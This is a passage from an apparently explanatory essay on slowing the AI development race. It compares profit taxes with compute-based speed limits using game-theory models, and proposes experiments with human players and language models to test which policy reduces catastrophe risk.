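This is more hopeful than Tan's result, in which the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect when a country deploys, because Tan assumes that a country that waits will suffer the same catastrophe when its rival deploys. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can watch each other and respond, so holding back can prevent the catastrophe. A tax that took the same share of all profits wouldn't change whether companies race or pause in their model either, since it would reduce the profits from both by the same proportion.

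In Gan's model, a promise by one company to slow down would do little. If one of the three developers slowed to the pace that is best for all of them, the others would slow only partly, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. If all three kept to that pace, the risk would be 6 percent. Six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026, but it covers safety controls and audits and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

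Unlike a tax, a common limit works even if developers want power instead of profit, and it doesn't require the government to guess which tax rate would produce the speed it wants. In the table, a limit that adds at most 12 months reduces the risk about as much as a two-thirds tax on the prize, without taking any of it.

A limit is harder to enforce than a tax, because inspectors would have to check how companies use their computing power. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while. A tax authority only has to measure profits, which companies already report. But it collects the tax years after the race, so the tax slows developers only if they believe early on that a future government will impose it.

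A government could combine a rent tax with a limit on the speed of AI development. If the limit protected the leading companies' rents, as its critics fear, the tax could take part of those rents. Because the limit would control the pace, the tax would not have to slow anyone down, and the government could refund losses to protect new companies without speeding up the race.

### What would settle the question

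Researchers could repeat Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment with different taxes. One group would pay a tax only on the winner's prize, another would pay the same rate on all its points, and a third would pay the tax on the prize to a charity the players had chosen. An Unsafe choice should also put both players' points at risk, since an AI catastrophe would harm more than the company that caused it. If players took fewer risks when the tax fell only on the prize, but not when it fell on all their points, that would support the inferences from Gan's model. If they took even fewer risks when the tax went to charity, it would matter how the government spent the money, as Bova and colleagues' model predicts.

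The prizes should range from very large to almost nothing, because halving the prize still leaves a strong temptation. Testing that many versions on people would be expensive. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play the same game, which would be a cheap way to choose the most useful versions to test on people. The models made more extreme choices than people did, so they could not replace human players.

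Experiments with small prizes cannot show what the leaders of AI companies want. Researchers would need to know how long each company tests a new model before releasing it and how much computing power it uses for safety. They could check whether these figures rise when a heavy tax on AI profits becomes more likely, for example after an election, and compare them with the figures for companies the tax would not cover. If share prices fell but the companies kept developing AI as fast as before, something other than profit would probably be driving the race.
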